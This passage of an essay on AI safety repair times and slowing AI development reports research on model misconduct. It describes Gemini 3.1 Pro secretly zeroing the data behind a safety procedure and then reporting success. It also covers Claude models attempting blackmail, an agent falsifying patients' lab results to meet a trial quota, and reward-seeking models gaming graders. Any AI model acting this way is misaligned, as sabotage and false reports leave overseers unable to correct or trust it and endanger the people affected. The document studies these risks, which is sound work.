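AI also can't shorten the time it takes to learn how a system behaves over months of real use. GPT-4o's sycophancy became clear to OpenAI only after the release, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Simulated users might have revealed it sooner, but only if someone had thought to look for it.

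The steps that AI can't speed up limit how quickly a safety problem can be fixed. Suppose a repair takes 12 months, of which eight are research that AI can speed up and four are human judgment, official approval and observation of the fix in use, which AI can't speed up. The repair will then take at least four months, however fast the research becomes.

| Speed-up of the research | Length of the whole repair | Speed-up of the whole repair |
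|---|---|---|
| none | 12 months | none |
| 2 times | 8 months | 1.5 times |
| 4 times | 6 months | 2 times |
| 10 times | 4.8 months | 2.5 times |
| unlimited | 4 months | 3 times |

If AI progress became twice as fast, the research for this repair would have to go four times as fast to keep up. If AI progress became three times as fast, the research would have to take no time. Beyond that, the repair would fall behind however much AI helped with the research. People could then keep up only by shortening the other four months, for example by agreeing in advance on who may approve a fix and what evidence they need.

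#### Trusting the help

AI assistance is useful only if the assistant does what researchers ask. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) placed 12 models in a simulated safety project at an AI company. The project would remove a model's internal representations of its own mental states. In the scenario's message history, the AI agent had objected and the project's leader had overruled it.

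Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered in 11 of 20 runs. In one, it replaced the data that controlled the removal with zeros, so the training appeared to succeed but removed nothing. It reported success and disclosed the change only after the project leader asked directly about what the summary had left out.

Among the other 11 models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered secretly, in one run of 20. Most of the 11 sometimes stopped or changed the work without permission but told the team. Lynch and colleagues caution that they searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, in part by testing Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the numbers don't rank the models fairly. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote in 12 of its runs that the situation might be a test. Still, if an assistant sabotages even a small share of its safety work, people must check all of it.

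Højmark and colleagues warn that if the grader is flawed, a reward-seeking assistant aims for what looks correct over what is correct. Even if it never objects to anything, it might produce a safety fix that passes every test its supervisors know how to run but fails later. Baig and colleagues also found that current models agree with expert preferences between safety research proposals less often than human researchers do. Both problems add to the human part of the repair, which AI can't speed up.

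### Whether fixes carry over to stronger systems

Kutasov and colleagues concluded that Claude's blackmail problem came largely from gaps in its safety training. Nearly all of Anthropic's training against harmful behavior consisted of conversations with users. That had been enough for chatbots, but Claude 4 models could also use tools and act on their own, and the training hadn't taught them how to behave when they did. The older training stopped being enough once models gained a new ability, even though progress from one model to the next had been gradual.

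The fix carried over to later Claude models, as measured by the blackmail test. How well it worked outside that test depended on the training method. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the tests, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the 4.6 models. In experiments, training on conversations about a user's dilemma worked as well on the tests using 1/28 as much text, and improved behavior more broadly. Kutasov and colleagues think teaching a model the reasons for good behavior helps it behave well in unfamiliar situations.

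The perfect scores since Haiku 4.5 are weaker evidence than they seem, because later models might recognize the blackmail scenario. To rule this out in their experiments, Kutasov and colleagues chose models whose initial training ended before Anthropic published the test. The new failures that Lynch and colleagues found in 2026 also show that solving one problem doesn't prevent similar ones. For instance, one of the models that covertly changed a project might never blackmail anyone.

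Comparisons across companies are mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025, later updated with models from 2026) gave AI agents 40 tasks with targets that tempted them to break rules. In one task, an agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualify. One model changed the lab results of 25 other patients so that they appeared to qualify.

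The researchers ran the same tasks on older and newer models from nine product families. The rate of serious violations rose in four families and fell in five:

| Family | Older model | Newer model | Change larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 40.0% | 62.8% | yes |
| GPT | 6.3% | 21.2% | yes |
| Qwen (small) | 39.2% | 43.8% | no |
| Kimi K2 | 32.5% | 33.8% | no |
| Claude Opus | 1.3% | 0.0% | no |
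| GLM | 30.4% | 25.0% | no |
| MiniMax M | 42.5% | 35.9% | no |
| Qwen (large) | 35.4% | 28.8% | no |
| Gemini Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | no |

Only the two largest increases were clearly more than chance variation. GLM, MiniMax and Gemini Pro did clearly improve on another measure, the average severity score across all runs, including the safe ones. The study didn't examine how the companies trained their models, so it can't explain the changes. GPT's increase might mean that an old fix stopped working, or that OpenAI's newer training put more weight on finishing tasks.

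*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) also compared successive releases, measuring how often harmful requests succeeded against models from four families. The success rate rose by 10% for Claude and 8% for GPT, and fell by 7% for Pixtral and 5% for Qwen. Claude's answers were still the least harmful overall, and Pixtral's were the most harmful. GPT became better at resisting harmful text-only requests but worse at resisting those that included other media, so a text-only test would have shown only the improvement.

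Fixes may become less likely to carry over as models learn more about how developers train and test them. Højmark and colleagues suggest that safety training could teach a reward-seeking model only what the grader wants in a particular setting and leave its underlying aim unchanged. As preliminary support, they cite a 2025 experiment by Schoen and colleagues in which safety training carried over significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

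Even a small risk that a fix will fail adds up over several generations of models. A fix with a 90% chance of surviving each new generation has only a 59% chance of surviving five. Developers can improve those odds by testing every new model for old problems and fixing any that return. But each repair has its own correction lag. If a repair takes five months and a company builds a new leading model every three months, the next model will be ready before the last one is fixed.

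## How slowing development changes the window

When a repair takes longer than the safety window lasts, people can speed up the repair or slow AI development. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. How much time pacing adds depends on what developers limit, when they start, and what they do in the meantime.

### Slowing, pausing and capping

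Both window formulas divide by the growth rate, so halving the rate doubles the window. In the earlier example, with a warning level of 50 and a danger level of 100, the linear window grows from 10 years to 20 and the exponential one from 1.7 years to 3.4. The rate halved in the exponential case is the continuous rate r, so annual growth falls from 50% to about 22%. The window also doubles when AI speeds up its own development, provided the slowdown halves the pace at every level of capability.

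If a pause falls between the two levels and growth then resumes at the old pace, the window grows by the length of the pause. A pause before the warning delays both levels equally, so the window stays the same and people gain time only to prepare for problems they can already foresee.

The extra time helps only if detection and repair continue during the pause. Suppose a fix takes two years from the first visible sign, about three and a half months longer than the 1.7-year window. A four-month pause is enough if the work continues at full speed. If the work continues at half speed, the pause must last about seven months, and if it stops, no pause is long enough.

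A cap on yearly gains turns exponential growth into linear growth. If developers may add no more than 5 units a year, the window lengthens from 1.7 years to 10. A cap of 20 units helps much less, because capability is already rising by about 20 units a year when it reaches 50, so the cap only stops it from speeding up further.

| Measure, starting at the warning level | Window |
|---|---|
| None (50% growth a year) | 1.7 years |
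| Gains capped at 20 units a year | 2.5 years |
| One-year pause | 2.7 years |
| Growth rate halved | 3.4 years |
| Gains capped at 5 units a year | 10 years |

A cap on percentage growth also lengthens the window when growth feeds on itself. With the feedback strength b at 0.5, the window was less than eight months. Holding growth to 50% a year would make it exponential again and bring the window back to 1.7 years.

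These figures assume the measure starts as soon as the warning appears. If people take a year to agree on it, capability will have reached 75, and only eight and a half months will remain at the old pace. Halving the growth rate then adds eight and a half months instead of 20. A one-year pause still adds a full year, so a late start weakens pausing less than slowing.

The effect of a cap also depends on whether it limits gains in index points or in hours. In the earlier index example, the warning comes at an 8-hour horizon and danger at 160 hours. A cap that cuts yearly gains from 29 points to 15 lengthens the window from 9 months to 17, but the horizon still grows eightfold each year. If the cap instead limited growth to 56 hours a year, the amount gained in the first year after the warning under the 15-point cap, the window would last 33 months.

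### Gan's model of a paced takeoff

This arithmetic treats extra time as good in itself. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks when extra time lowers the risk of catastrophe, which he defines as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. His model covers the takeoff from the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder, which replaces human programmers, to TED-AI, which beats top human experts. Capability runs from 0 at Automated Coder to 1 at TED-AI.

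The model starts with compute, which doubles every six months. An AI company divides it among serving customers, research on capabilities and research on safety. At full speed the shares are 45%, 50% and 5%. The pace of capability growth is

pace = φ(F) · √(xK)

where F is capability, K is total compute and x is the share that goes to capability research. The factor φ rises tenfold over the takeoff, because better models do faster research.

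Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, that makes every later model less dangerous. The danger at any moment is a hazard, the chance per month that the catastrophe happens, given that it hasn't happened yet:

hazard = (h(F) + k(F) · pace) · e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the **state hazard**, the danger of having a model of that capability. It grows with every month the model exists, because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. The term with k(F) is the **step hazard**, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody knows yet. It grows with every increase in capability, however long the increase takes.

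#### Why slowing alone can add risk

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the state hazard is 0.01 a month at every level and the step hazards for the whole climb add up to 0.1. A ten-month climb has a total hazard of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. A twenty-month climb has a total hazard of 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, because the world spends twice as long with dangerous models and takes the same steps. A total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H), so slowing down raises the probability from 18% to 26%.

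Slowing can lower the risk only through what people learn in the extra months. The next table adds safety research that cuts the hazard by a fixed percentage each month:

| Monthly cut in hazard from research | Ten-month climb | Twenty-month climb |
|---|---|---|
| none | 18% | 26% |
| 10% | 12% | 12% |
| 20% | 8% | 6% |

In this example, research has to cut the hazard by more than about 10% a month for the slower climb to be safer. A smaller monthly cut is enough if the danger is concentrated near the top of the climb, as in Gan's scenario, because researchers will have learned more before they reach it.

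Gan finds the same effect for a rule that holds capability research to 7.7% of compute, which stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieves nothing, the rule raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

#### The scenario's numbers

Gan's main inputs are judgments from the AI Futures Project, not measurements. The group estimates that a takeoff at full speed would last 18 months and have a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. Others put the danger much lower. Gan cites a forecast of a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% to 10% chance.

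Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the hazard, so Gan inferred it from an estimate by the AI Futures Project. The project thinks that a system of outside risk assessments and government limits would cut the probability from 75% to about 40%. Gan treated this system as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues and compute stays constant. To produce that cut, each month of research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard, which leaves 36% after 12 months. The hazard after the pause therefore falls from 1.386 to 0.493. Adding 0.018 for the pause itself gives 0.511, which corresponds to a probability of 40%.

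Gan chose the rate to match a judgment that safety research works this well, so the scenario shows what would follow if that judgment were right but isn't evidence for it.

Putting all compute into safety would multiply safety's share by 20, but Gan assumes diminishing returns, so researchers would learn only 2.7 times as fast. The hazard would then halve every 2.9 months. In his example, a regulator limits the hazard to about 5% a month for the whole industry. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's hazard would be 57 times that limit, so researchers would need to halve it about 5.8 times, which would take just over 17 months.

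Under Gan's learn-then-replay policy, a company spends the first year only on safety research. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can follow the original 18-month path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and it puts the other seven-eighths into safety. At the assumed rate of learning, the chance of catastrophe is 2%. If research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes, the chance rises to 8%, but the company still stays under the monthly limit.

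That policy gives customers nothing for 30 months, which no company is likely to accept voluntarily. A less demanding version sets aside 7.5 months for learning and then keeps about 39% of compute for customers. It also leaves a risk of 8%, but stays under the limit only if research is at least as productive as Gan assumes.

#### When to learn

In the scenario, the second half of the capability range takes only the last three months, and three-quarters of the danger falls in those months. A 12-month pause at the start, with the research compute moved to safety, cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. A pause helps less the later it starts. If the company then follows its original development path, even a short pause that starts after month 16.7 adds risk, because the existing model is already so dangerous and little capability growth remains for the pause to make safer.

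Later pauses look better if stronger models are more useful for safety research and old lessons stop applying. Suppose research becomes three times as productive over the takeoff, while half of what people learn at the beginning no longer applies at the end. The best time to start the pause is then nine months in. Waiting until then leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. This small gain exists only if people can tell how far the takeoff has gone.

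Unlike the safety window, Gan's model does not include a warning. In it, researchers learn steadily from the first day, whether or not they have seen a problem. If some dangers are invisible until an AI model reaches the warning level, people would learn less about those dangers during an earlier pause than the scenario implies.

### An agreement to pause weakens as compute grows

A country that pauses alone may lose its lead. In the companion paper *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) studies a leading country and a rival six months behind. The rival would need 12 months to overtake a leader that stopped, because at first it gets 81% of its progress from the leader's advances, and that source runs out as it catches up.

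If both countries pause for a year and continue their safety research, the chance of catastrophe is 27%, compared with 80% if both race. A one-year pause by the leader alone lowers the chance almost as much, to 29%, but the leader would lose its lead by pausing longer. A joint pause can last longer, and after two years the chance is 7%. That figure assumes the first country to complete the takeoff ends the danger from both, for example by using its AI for defence. If the rival's takeoff continues and remains dangerous, the chance is 79%.

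Each country would still be tempted to advance in secret. Gan assigns invented payoffs of 2.5 to a country that cooperates, 3.2 to one that cheats successfully, and 1.0 to one whose cheating is discovered in time for its rival to resume the race. With these payoffs, cheating stops being attractive once the chance of discovery in time reaches 32%, because its expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for cooperating.

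Keeping up that chance gets harder because compute keeps growing during the pause. If the rival starts cheating on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. After a year of honest pausing it needs 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Inspectors must therefore find violations ever faster, which costs more. Eventually the inspections cost more than the countries gain from cooperating:

| Terms of the agreement | Can hold until |
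|---|---|
| Gan's basic example | month 18.9 |
| Both countries also carry out the same verified safety research | month 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | month 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | it can't start |

The exact months mean little because Gan had no evidence for how much a country values survival or control. The more dependable finding is that a pause becomes easier to break every month if compute can keep growing, so a long agreement would need inspections that improve over time or a limit on new chips. The AI Futures Project's own Plan A has the United States and China pausing for five years, longer than any of these versions could last.

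### How much time is enough?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

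Amodei thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time couldn't deceive people or act on their own in any coherent way. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models have these abilities, so researchers can learn from them. Amodei believes that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if people spend it on safety.

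A second essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), says the right choices can make the risks "very small". It proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones, and it rejects stopping or pausing AI development. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait itself.

The AI Futures Project replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), which argues that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even with AI helping on safety research. The United States isn't nearly that far ahead of China, so the group thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. It wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the country is serious, and to resume slowly only if negotiations fail.

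The group also estimated how long various measures would delay the SAR (its Superhuman AI Researcher) and TED-AI.

| Measure | Delay to the SAR | Delay to TED-AI |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

If the SAR marked the warning level for some problem and TED-AI marked the danger level, the longer wait would add one and a half to three months to the window, and the 14-day wait would add two weeks. These are differences between medians, and Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. Delaying one large training run by six weeks while other research continues would, by the same modelling, push dangerous capabilities back by only two or three days.

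Others were harsher. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, by the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a slower car is still in danger and the driver needs to stop. The comparison has some force, because nobody knows where the danger level is, and slowing down only lengthens the time before AI reaches it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

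Much of this dispute is about how quickly safety research reduces the danger. Gan set his monthly limit so that keeping to it would delay development by 12 months. If research is half as productive as he assumes, the delay grows to 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, to 52. Nobody has measured this productivity, and a fourfold difference in it is enough to move the delay from Amodei's year or two to the much longer slowdown the AI Futures Project wants.

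Past repairs have taken from five months for blackmail to at least ten years for reward hacking, so they don't settle how long a slowdown should last either. The longer estimate seems safer to plan on, because a slowdown has to last as long as the slowest repair that matters. People can also end a slowdown early if the research goes well, but they may not be able to arrange a longer one after the danger has become obvious.

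### Objections to slowing down

#### Rivals would not slow down

A company that slows down alone may lose customers and influence to faster ones. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that compete for a commercial prize. Each company gains from finishing early. A catastrophe caused by its haste would also ruin the other two, but the company ignores their losses. In the model, the takeoff lasts 18 months if the companies race. A common rule that served their joint interests would extend the takeoff to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%.

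If only one company adopted the slower pace, its rivals would slow down only partly, and the risk would fall much less than under a common rule. This supports Amodei's view that companies in democratic countries need to coordinate, though some of that coordination would be legally difficult without government help. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. But the accord doesn't limit how fast they develop AI, so in the model they would race as before.

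Competition between countries is harder to manage. Amodei rejects a pause mainly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), an earlier proposal from the AI Futures Project, offers a partial answer. It points out that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker American models to learn from and less advanced methods to steal.

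The rival Gan describes gets most of its early progress from the leader, which fits that argument. But slowing at home achieves less if the rival keeps racing. Gan finds that some domestic rules lower the risk from the leader's own AI but raise the risk for the world. These rules delay the leader mostly near the end of the takeoff, so the rival, whose safety research is weaker, catches up when AI is already very capable.

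#### People would wait longer for the benefits

The September essay predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Each year of delay could therefore lead to many more deaths. Amodei's own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Gan estimates a narrower cost, the lost value of AI companies' services. The strict version of learn-then-replay gives up 13% of the value over five years, and the cheaper version gives up 4.1%. Over two years, the strict version gives up all of it and the cheaper version about half. The five-year figures are small partly because AI is far more useful by the end of the period, when companies serve customers at full speed. These figures also leave out deaths that better medicine could have prevented.

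However, these figures omit the benefits that a catastrophe would destroy. A delay postpones cures, but a permanent loss of control could prevent most of them. How long a delay is worth accepting depends on how much risk it removes, and therefore on how productive safety research is. Slowing development also need not withhold existing benefits, since a company could stop training stronger models and still use its current ones in medicine.

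#### Compute would pile up for a later jump

Chip factories would keep running during a pause, and developers could use the extra compute to catch up afterwards. In Gan's equations, a company that pauses for a year at the start and then returns to its usual research share completes the takeoff after about 23 months. The pause delays the end by only five months, because the takeoff then takes 11 months instead of 18. A window late in the takeoff could even be shorter than without the pause.

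The danger of catching up depends on what determines the step hazard. Gan assumes that only the size of the capability gain matters, so a faster climb shortens the time spent with dangerous models. Under that assumption, a year's pause at the start lowers the risk by nearly five percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it. But if a leap is more dangerous than the same gain in small steps, the faster climb could raise the risk. There is good reason to fear leaps, because the argument for slow takeoff depends on weaker systems revealing the faults of stronger ones.

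Developers can avoid a jump by also limiting the pace after the pause. In the learn-then-replay policy, the company keeps to the original 18-month climb and gives the extra compute to safety research. This requires a rule that still applies after the pause ends, when the pressure to catch up would be greatest.

### Speed limits in the SAFE AI Act

Hashim and colleagues note that the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act is the first bill in the US Congress to directly address the speed of AI development. The draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that evaluates AI, make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs". The center could also require a certain level of human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. According to the Office of Congresswoman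 Sara Jacobs, violations would bring civil penalties, and states could adopt stronger rules.

Limits on inputs such as compute are easier to check than limits on capabilities, and the AI Futures Project favors a cap on the compute that companies use for AI research. But progress doesn't fall in proportion to compute. Gan calculates that halving the share of compute for capability research would lengthen the takeoff only from 18 months to 22, because total compute keeps growing. By the same formula, doubling the takeoff to 36 months would require cutting the share from 50% to about 3.4%. A fixed cap on the amount of research compute, rather than its share, would stop that compute from growing and slow progress more.

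A limit on capabilities would change the window directly, but regulators would have to choose the scale for measuring capabilities carefully. To show a violation, they would also have to measure the strongest models more precisely than METR now can.

Because of the bill's 18-month delay, its limits would probably not start before mid-2028. Under the AI Futures Project's forecasts, that would be too late for any problem that first appears with the SAR.
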